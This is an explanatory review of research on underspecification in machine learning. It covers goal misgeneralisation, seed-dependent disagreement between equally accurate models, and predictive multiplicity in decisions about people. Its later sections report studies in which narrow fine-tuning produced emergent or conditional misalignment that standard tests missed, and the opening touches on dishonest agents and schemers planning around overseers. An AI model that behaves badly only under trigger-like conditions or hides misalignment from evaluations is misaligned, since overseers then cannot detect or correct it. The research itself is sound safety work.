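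Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Greater competence doesn't solve the problem, because they already assume agents that act optimally after any distribution shift. They say the result also applies to systems that aren't agents, including the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and an inductive bias towards honest answers could still make them rare.

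### Which proxy an agent learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect of training history more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, using three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents were trained on one target, and the other 96 on one target followed by another. Each test maze contained two objects, often in combinations the agent had never seen, and the researchers recorded which object the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes each.

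The agent kept its preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If both targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Earlier learning partly determines which of the policies that score well on the latest task the agent ends up with.

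In Brown and Young's experiments, shape generally mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both groups used convolutional networks, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using a small model of how the value of each feature changes during training. They report strong accuracy, including on types of training history not used to fit the model, but only for simple mazes.

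### Does the agent have a goal?

Calling "move right" the CoinRun agent's goal goes beyond what was observed. The agent may just have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, without representing any destination. The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning also applies here, since many goals fit the agent's behaviour in the test levels. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might have been heading for a tall wall. The experiment with the permeable wall counts against that explanation, but it can't rule out every alternative.

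Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares how well a range of possible goals and a range of fixed rules for choosing actions predict an agent's path. In a small gridworld, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while the path of a policy that got stuck had a 7% probability. But the result depends on which goals and rules the test includes and how plausible each is assumed to be beforehand. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and they ran it on the gridworld rather than on CoinRun.

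Shah and colleagues answer the objection with a weaker definition of "goal". They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. On this view, the word is justified if it helps predict what the agent will do. Brown and Young's results provide some support. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, so that the difference between two scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The training reward did not require the agents' choices to be this consistent.

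This is a good reason to describe the agents as having preferences, but a network that responds to each shape and colour with a fixed strength could produce the same pattern without any planning. The looser definition is also broad enough to include an image classifier that used snow to separate wolves from huskies, which Shah and colleagues say can be interpreted as having the goal of detecting snow. By that standard, the classifier that calls a bird in the street a car also has a misgeneralised goal, and the term adds little to saying that it learned the wrong rule.

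Some warnings about advanced AI rely on a stronger meaning of "pursuing a goal". Shah and colleagues imagine a system, much like Carlsmith's schemer, that would have to represent its goal and plan around its overseers. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't show a network learning to run its own search for ways to reach an objective. The experiments do show that a correct reward can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong thing. An agent that kept both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" as hypotheses about its reward could notice when they conflict, and some later methods for CoinRun attempt this.

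## Measured disagreement among image, text and medical models

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained models for photographs, medical images, sentences and hospital records many times, changing only the random seed, to find out what the training procedure left undecided. They first checked that the copies of each model had nearly the same held-out score. Then they gave every copy a stress test, such as pixelated photographs or images from an unfamiliar camera, and measured how much the scores varied.

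A wide spread in stress-test scores doesn't by itself prove underspecification. If the copies with the best held-out scores also did best on the stress test, the copies weren't equally good to begin with. And if the stress test is small, chance alone will spread the scores. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked how well the held-out score predicted the stress-test score, and whether the copies differed in systematic ways that chance would not explain.

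For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a bigger model pretrained on a much larger collection. Of the two stress tests, ImageNet-C corrupts the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives each model's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

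| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated photographs as on clean ones. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs poorly predicted how it would rank on corrupted ones. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies also varied, and they varied more than ResNet-50's on photographs with altered contrast.

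### Medical images and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The copies' scores varied more on a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test. For two of the copies, they plotted how often the disease was present at each predicted risk. The two copies' plots were nearly identical for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera would therefore need to interpret the same predicted risk differently depending on which copy it had.

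D'Amour and colleagues have weaker evidence on skin conditions, and they call these results exploratory. The accuracy of ten copies of the model varied more within some skin types than it did overall, especially types II and IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. But type II made up only 10.7% of the test images, and scores on a sample that small vary about three times as much as scores on the full set. When they shuffled the skin-type labels, 29% of the shuffles produced at least as much variation as the real labels did for type II, and 3% did so for type IV. They ran this check on four skin types, and the chance that at least one would give a result as low as 3% by luck is roughly 11%.

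The hospital model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Doctors usually order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones when a patient worries them, so the time of a test partly reflects their concern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and differed more from one another. In two networks that differed only in the seed, the changes reversed many decisions about who was at risk, and the reversals in one network were mostly for different patients or times than those in the other.

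A network that relies less on timing would better suit a hospital whose routines differ from those in the data. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test. The networks therefore didn't have to use the time of day to fit the training data, and the seed helped determine how much they used it.

The language models varied in how much they relied on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how much closer each copy rated sentences about various jobs to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". Across 100 copies, the correlation between this gap and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The copies' agreement with human judgements of similarity stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Some copies differed in the seed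 of BERT's original training, so the range doesn't come from fine-tuning alone.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The widest spread comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a data set in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

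In MNLI, a sentence often implies another that reuses its words. A model can therefore score well by looking for shared words and ignoring grammar. The HANS test contains pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies only on shared words will get every such pair wrong, while guessing would get half right.

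| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, all five kinds of misleading word overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The seed had a large effect on accuracy for sentences with swapped subjects and objects, but almost none for passive sentences, where every copy failed. An inductive bias shared by all the copies can explain the failure on passives, and training with more seeds would not have revealed it through disagreement, because those copies would have failed in the same way. Even on the swapped sentences, most copies tended to use the shortcut, and the best copy got a third of these sentences wrong.

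D'Amour and colleagues found the same instability in a larger version of BERT. Their 100 copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI but varied widely on HANS, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined whether copies that use different strategies also have weights in different regions, by measuring the loss along a straight line from one copy's weights to another's. Between a copy that used the shortcut and one that handled grammar better, the loss on ordinary examples rose and then fell. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 copies by their HANS scores gives essentially the same groups as grouping them by which copies a low-loss line can join.

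The groups were less distinct for another HANS shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it. Curved paths with nearly constant loss joined the two main groups, and networks along those paths did poorly on HANS. Two networks can use different strategies even when a straight line of low loss connects them. In the two-feature example, every point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has zero training loss, but the two ends use different features.

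These are early results. The largest BERT has 340 million weights, far fewer than today's leading language models. Newer studies have found disagreement between equally accurate models in other settings, but the amount depends heavily on the task and how disagreement is measured.

### Two ways to count disagreement

Accuracy is a poor guide to how often two models give the same answer. Suppose two models sort 100 cases into two classes, and each is right 90 times. They never disagree if they make the same ten mistakes, but they disagree on 20 cases if their mistakes don't overlap. If their mistakes are independent, they are expected to disagree on 18.

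To measure disagreement among more than two models, Apicella and colleagues use ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two of the models give different answers. They credit it to Marx and co-authors, who introduced it in 2020 along with discrepancy, the largest number of answers that could change if one model replaced another. The table compares the two measures for ten models that are each wrong on ten of the 100 cases.

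| Where the mistakes fall | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models miss the same cases | 0% | 0% |
| Five models miss one set of ten, five miss another | 20% | 20% |
| Each model misses a different ten | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the models' answers conflict on every case, but replacing one model with another never changes more than 20 answers. Ambiguity is more relevant to a person who wants to know whether any acceptable model would have decided differently, while discrepancy matters more to a company about to replace its model. Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so ambiguity figures from ten models aren't comparable with those from a hundred.

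Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn at random agree on a particular case. Researchers use it to show how evenly the models are divided about that case, which neither of the previous measures does. Two random draws agree about 90% of the time if 95 of 100 models would approve a loan, and half the time if 50 would, although ambiguity counts both cases the same.

Having many models with nearly equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that they disagree much. Apicella and colleagues found that varying the initial weights often caused the most disagreement, but it also spread out the accuracies, so fewer networks tended to fall within the chosen tolerance of the best accuracy.

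Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave the same answer to see whether they relied on the same evidence. They used four methods to assign each input feature a share of the credit for the answer. On tabular data, the most credited features generally overlapped least when the networks differed in their initial weights. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. These scores describe an association between features and answers, and the researchers don't claim that the scores reveal how a network computes its answer.

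### How much of the variation is luck?

The best counter-evidence comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good models can get different scores on it by chance. To measure this effect, Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs, with a gap of 1.4 percentage points between the highest and lowest scores.

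Jordan then split the test photographs in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Anyone who trained many networks and kept the one with the highest test score would gain almost nothing on new photographs.

The networks' mistakes on different photographs were almost independent. For instance, 36.2% of networks classified one photograph correctly and 60.7% another. If those results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. If each photograph were a separate biased coin flip, the networks' test scores would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan measured. From the small difference, Jordan estimates that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

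Jordan explains the coin flips with a property that Jiang and colleagues found in 2021. If one trains many networks and counts their answers as votes, the vote shares are roughly calibrated. For example, among photographs that 35% of the networks call a cat, about 35% are cats.

The consequences are easiest to work out with two classes. Suppose a share q of the networks calls an input positive, and such inputs really are positive with probability q. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

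q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

On a given input, whether a network is right varies between seeds with variance q(1 − q), which is half of that error rate. If mistakes on different inputs are independent, the variance of the score on n test inputs is

error rate / 2n.

At a 10% error rate, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points on 10,000 inputs and 1.1 percentage points on 400. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the variation almost perfectly.

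This is a serious objection to drawing strong conclusions from a gap of a point or two between seeds, particularly for small groups of patients. It also refutes the claim that ordinary training leaves large differences in true accuracy on the training distribution, at least for well-tuned image classifiers. Unstable fine-tuning can be an exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

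### What the objection leaves standing

The same calculation predicts that equally accurate networks will disagree about individual cases. Two randomly chosen networks give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), which equals the error rate. Two networks that are each 90% accurate would therefore disagree on about 10% of cases, in the middle of the possible range. Jordan's networks came close to this prediction. After a longer training run, pairs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of photographs, and pairs that differed only by a 0.1% change to one initial weight disagreed on 5.14%. Overall accuracy can be almost the same for every seed even when the networks split almost evenly on a particular photograph.

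Jordan also found real, though small, differences between networks under distribution shift. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues found that the variation between their ResNet-50 copies was about what randomly distributed mistakes would produce on ordinary ImageNet, but larger than that on ObjectNet.

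Chance can't explain the biggest spreads. If the BERT copies' mistakes were independent, their scores would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points even on a test of only 100 swapped sentences, whatever the error rate, but McCoy and colleagues measured 17 points. For a test set of 50,000 images, the corresponding limit is 0.22 points, and the ResNet-50 copies varied by 2.4 points on pixelated photographs.

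Calibrated voting is also an approximation that fits some models poorly. If the votes were calibrated, two copies would disagree about as often as each is wrong.

| Model and ordinary test | Error rate | Disagreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| BERT, MNLI | about 16% | 6.9% |

In all three rows, the copies share more mistakes than they would if their votes were calibrated. Common pretrained weights may be part of the reason for BiT and BERT, but the ResNet-50 copies did not start from shared weights. Of the 9,815 MNLI test examples, all 100 BERT copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. So on the examples where the copies were all right or all wrong, they were wrong about 7% of the time. With calibrated votes, such shared mistakes would be very rare. Some of the 526 examples arguably have incorrect labels,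 as McCoy and colleagues point out, but others test counting or knowledge of the world, for example.

### Decisions about people

For someone applying for parole or a job, a model's overall accuracy matters less than whether another equally accurate model would have given a different answer. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this question with data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. They assembled records of 17,542 releases, 39% of which were followed by a new prison sentence within five years. They searched for simple scoring rules with whole-number weights and about the same accuracy.

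Singh and Castillo found many such rules, but the rules agreed about individual prisoners much more often than their accuracy alone would guarantee. Rules with different weights can make the same decisions, as the two-feature example shows for familiar inputs. Singh and Castillo also required each rule to raise the score for adverse factors and lower it for progress in rehabilitation, which limits how much the rules can differ. Their result doesn't show that neural networks trained on the same records would agree as often.

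For the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the rules assigns. A prisoner would then count as high-risk only if every rule rated them high-risk, so no prisoner could complain that another equally good rule would have been more lenient. But the tool would miss at least as many reoffenders as it would using any single rule, and external auditors had already criticised RisCanvi for missing many.

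Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the EU's AI Act already makes such disagreement legally relevant. The Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and education, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. They read the Act as requiring providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole data sets. They argue that if equally accurate models give conflicting answers about someone, none of those models can make a reliable prediction for that person.

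They recommend that providers retrain their system several times, for example with different seeds, settings or samples of the data, and record how much the results conflict for each person. The organisation using the system could then send cases with conflicting results to a human. Retraining works with any kind of model, and an auditor could do it too. The legal argument is still untested because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

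Disagreement between models is a good reason to doubt a decision, but agreement is a weaker reason to trust one. Each BERT copy got about 1,570 of the MNLI examples wrong, and all 100 copies shared about a third of those mistakes, so an audit based only on disagreement would miss that third.

To catch more errors, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* also checks whether each model's prediction stays the same when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. In tests that included fine-tuned large language models, using several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that escaped human review and moderately increased the number of cases sent to reviewers. The paper warns that models may still agree on a wrong answer. Every copy of BERT got at least 96% of the passive sentences in HANS wrong, so comparing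 seeds would have revealed very few of those mistakes.

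## Disagreement among large language models trained alike

The BERT copies that disagreed about swapped sentences were small by today's standards, and the seed might matter less for a larger model trained on more text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If two models matched the true frequencies of their training text exactly, they would give the same probabilities throughout that kind of text, even if their seeds differed.

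Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how close training comes to this. They took two models that differed only in the seed and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The models belonged to the Pythia family and had between 14 million and 410 million weights, with five seeds for each of five sizes. The divergence went through four phases:

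| Training steps | What the models are learning | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little; all tokens remain about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | How to use it better | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

The models' loss fell throughout, even while their predictions were diverging. Suppose four words can come next, with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Two untrained models give each word 0.25, so they agree and both have a loss of 1.39. Later, one model predicts 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other predicts 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Both now have a loss of 1.07, but the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.22 because they make different mistakes.

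The smallest models never reconverged and finished about as far apart as they began. Larger models converged on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but their predictions for rare words ended up further apart than before training. An average over all tokens can therefore hide disagreement about the nouns and verbs that carry most of a sentence's meaning.

Most of these models came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine seeds at each size to the existing one. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. *PolyPythias* compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time on questions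 with four equally common answers. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for models this small.

### Abilities that depend on the seed

Extra capacity can also sharpen the differences between seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "The bird will sing" into "Will the bird sing?" A model can do this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions for "The bird that can swim will sing", where the second rule produces "Can the bird that swim will sing?" No training question distinguished the two rules.

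They trained each model with 80 random seeds and tested it on sentences that did distinguish the rules. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, so they had learned a definite rule, and the seed determined which one. The training text also contained plain statements whose structure favoured one rule or the other. Even when all of these favoured the grammatical rule, models trained with some seeds learned the wrong one.

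In another experiment, increasing model size did remove the split between seeds. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and continued training them on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the seeds of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Every seed of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or higher.

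In the multiple-choice task, the seeds that failed had not yet learned something that models with more capacity learned more easily. In the grammar task, both rules fitted every training question, so the training data did not favor the right rule, even for a more capable model. Scale should help more with disagreements like those in the multiple-choice task.

These results also complicate claims that abilities appear suddenly at a certain size. If the chance of learning an ability rises gradually from 10% to 90% as models grow, a developer who trains one model of each size will usually see an abrupt jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sudden gains at random times during the training of the Pythia models and traced them to the models learning an attention pattern the task needed.

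### Similar representations

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a more optimistic view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that the representations of networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for it. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested the hypothesis by checking whether different models place the same inputs close together, and they expected convergence to increase as models grow and improve.

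Later tests support a narrower claim. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that a model's size and the way researchers combine its layers can inflate similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the similarity that remains when inputs are matched at random. After the correction, larger models were no longer much more similar in the overall geometry of their representations. They still agreed more on each input's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that some of the original evidence may reflect spurious correlations.

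Even networks with identical representations can behave differently. Suppose two networks both represent the features x1 and x2 perfectly, but one computes its output with weights (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Their representations would be identical under any measure, but the networks would give opposite answers at (1, −1).

A similarity score calculated on training inputs can also fail to show that two networks have learned different things. If one network represents only x1 and the other only x2, their representations are identical on every training input, because x1 = x2 there.

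The hypothesis also leaves causal questions open. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects it in favour of a weaker claim, describes the proposed shared model as reproducing the pointwise mutual information of events, log(P(a, b)/(P(a)·P(b))). This measures how much more often two events occur together than by chance. In the earlier example of rain and umbrellas, it is log(0.45/0.25), or about 0.59, whichever causes the other. Two models could therefore match these statistics perfectly and still disagree about whether opening an umbrella makes rain more likely.

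### A narrow lesson that fits two rules

Fine-tuning makes competing solutions easier to identify because the new data are often narrow enough for researchers to list some rules that fit. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The rules "write insecure code when asked for code" and "behave badly in general" both fit the training examples.

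The reported rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the widely quoted 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting answers. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Training on bad advice can have a stronger effect than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on 168 prompts outside their training topic and found misaligned answers 27% of the time after training on bad medical or bad sports advice, and 35% after bad financial advice.

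A version of the two-feature example shows how training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on other tasks. Let a model's tendency to give a harmful answer be g + n·c, where c is 1 for coding requests and 0 for all others. Training on insecure code requires only that g + n = 1.

| Solution (g, n) | Coding request | Other request |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| General (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
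| Gradient descent from zero (½, ½) | 1 | ½ |

Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so half of the bad behaviour spreads to other requests. More of it can spread if the model already has a strong internal direction for general bad behaviour. Suppose the tendency is 3g + n·c, so a change in g has three times the effect of the same change in n. Gradient descent then ends at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1, and the tendency on other requests is 0.9.

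Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. They scored answers from 0 to 10 for alignment and measured how much worse a model did after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Five of the 12 showed a statistically significant difference, marked here with an asterisk, for at least one seed:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
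|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.1* | 4.4* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0* | 1.2* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion) | 1.3 | 2.3* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.0 | 2.1* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.3 | 1.0* |

They describe the last three as inconsistent, but the asterisks marking significance exaggerate the contrast. Llama's first result was almost the same size as Qwen3-235B's, but only Qwen3-235B's was significant. With two seeds per model, it's hard to tell how much the outcome varies. Still, the effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so larger models may reach the harmful solution more consistently across seeds.

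### Why the general solution wins

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, using measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a better-aligned alternative by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training. No run was much better aligned than another without also having a higher training loss.

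Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, they could stop before the misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. But Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, so stopping early may mean accepting a slightly worse fit. The early-stopping result doesn't show that ordinary training can reach a narrow solution that fits just as well.

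In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the general solution uses something the model already contains. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-weight Qwen model the same responses twice, with a prompt that described the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in the model's internal activity to find four directions for each of four topics, and the directions for different topics overlapped far more than expected by chance. Blocking activity along these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding this activity to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

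This supports the idea of a ready-made direction, but blocking that direction also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it didn't produce the narrow solution. If the model were inferring that the code's author had bad intentions, insecure code presented as teaching material should do less harm. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, however, the educational version led to misaligned answers at least as often as the version without that framing. All the measurements come from this one model.

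What these models learn is also only partly general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Changing the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping the same content roughly halved the rate of misalignment. In terms of the example, c takes values between 0 and 1 as well as 0 and 1 themselves.

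### Solutions that pass the standard tests

Adding harmless answers to other requests should break the tie in the example, because g = 0 and n = 1 is then the only exact fit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found a similar result in real models in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with at least three seeds per mixture. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for the answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for answers as Python strings was still 22%.

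In another test, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Later training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't reliably remove this kind of conditional behaviour in models first trained on insecure code.

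Developers who test these models with only the standard questions can't distinguish them from models that behave well everywhere. The extra data rule out a model that behaves badly in general, but a model that behaves badly only when the request resembles the bad examples still fits well.

### Changing which solution fits

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals, adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When tested without that sentence, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

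They attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model's tendency to answer in Spanish is g + s·i, where i is 1 when the instruction is present and 0 otherwise. Before training, g is 0 and s is 0.9, since the model already mostly follows such instructions. Training needs to add only 0.1, which gradient descent splits equally between g and s, so the tendency without the instruction rises to 0.05. Without the instruction in the training prompts, g would have had to rise to 1.

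This calculation can't be the whole explanation. It predicts that even an irrelevant instruction would halve the effect, since s would start at 0 and share the change with g. But when Tan and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, only instructions that described the unwanted behaviour worked. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour from each.

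Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently tested the method in four settings, mostly with at least five seeds. One setting closely resembles the example of the bird and its background. In the training data, all restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience had high ratings and all others had low ones. The test data reversed the pattern. When the model was instructed during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, it kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. However, small changes in the wording of the instruction could matter. In a test of whether models flatter users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

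Developers can use inoculation prompting only if they can describe the wrong solution, and the instruction may become a trigger for it. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar to the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related method, though the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the unwanted behaviour when the model's representations of them are more similar to its representation of the original instruction.

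### What repeated runs leave unknown

In 2026, several groups repeated the later stages of training with different seeds. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers, but average scores have been fairly stable between repeated runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights to write code, using three seeds for each method. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most about 0.5 percentage points for the larger model and about 1 point for the smaller one. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an agent with 8 billion weights. Scores on tests with 50 to 127 tasks differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points, and the paper attributes these differences mostly to chance in the evaluation.

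Fine-tuning was less stable in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where variation between training runs was about twice the variation due to sampling. All three studies mainly compare average scores rather than individual answers. Tests like the Python-string prompt would show more about which solution each run had found.

These repetitions also start from the same pretrained weights, so they cannot show what a different pretraining seed would have changed. The largest models in PolyPythias have 410 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 1,600 times as many. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that pretrained a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model with ten seeds but didn't release the intermediate versions. Comparing leading models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of the seed, because their data, architectures and later training also differ.

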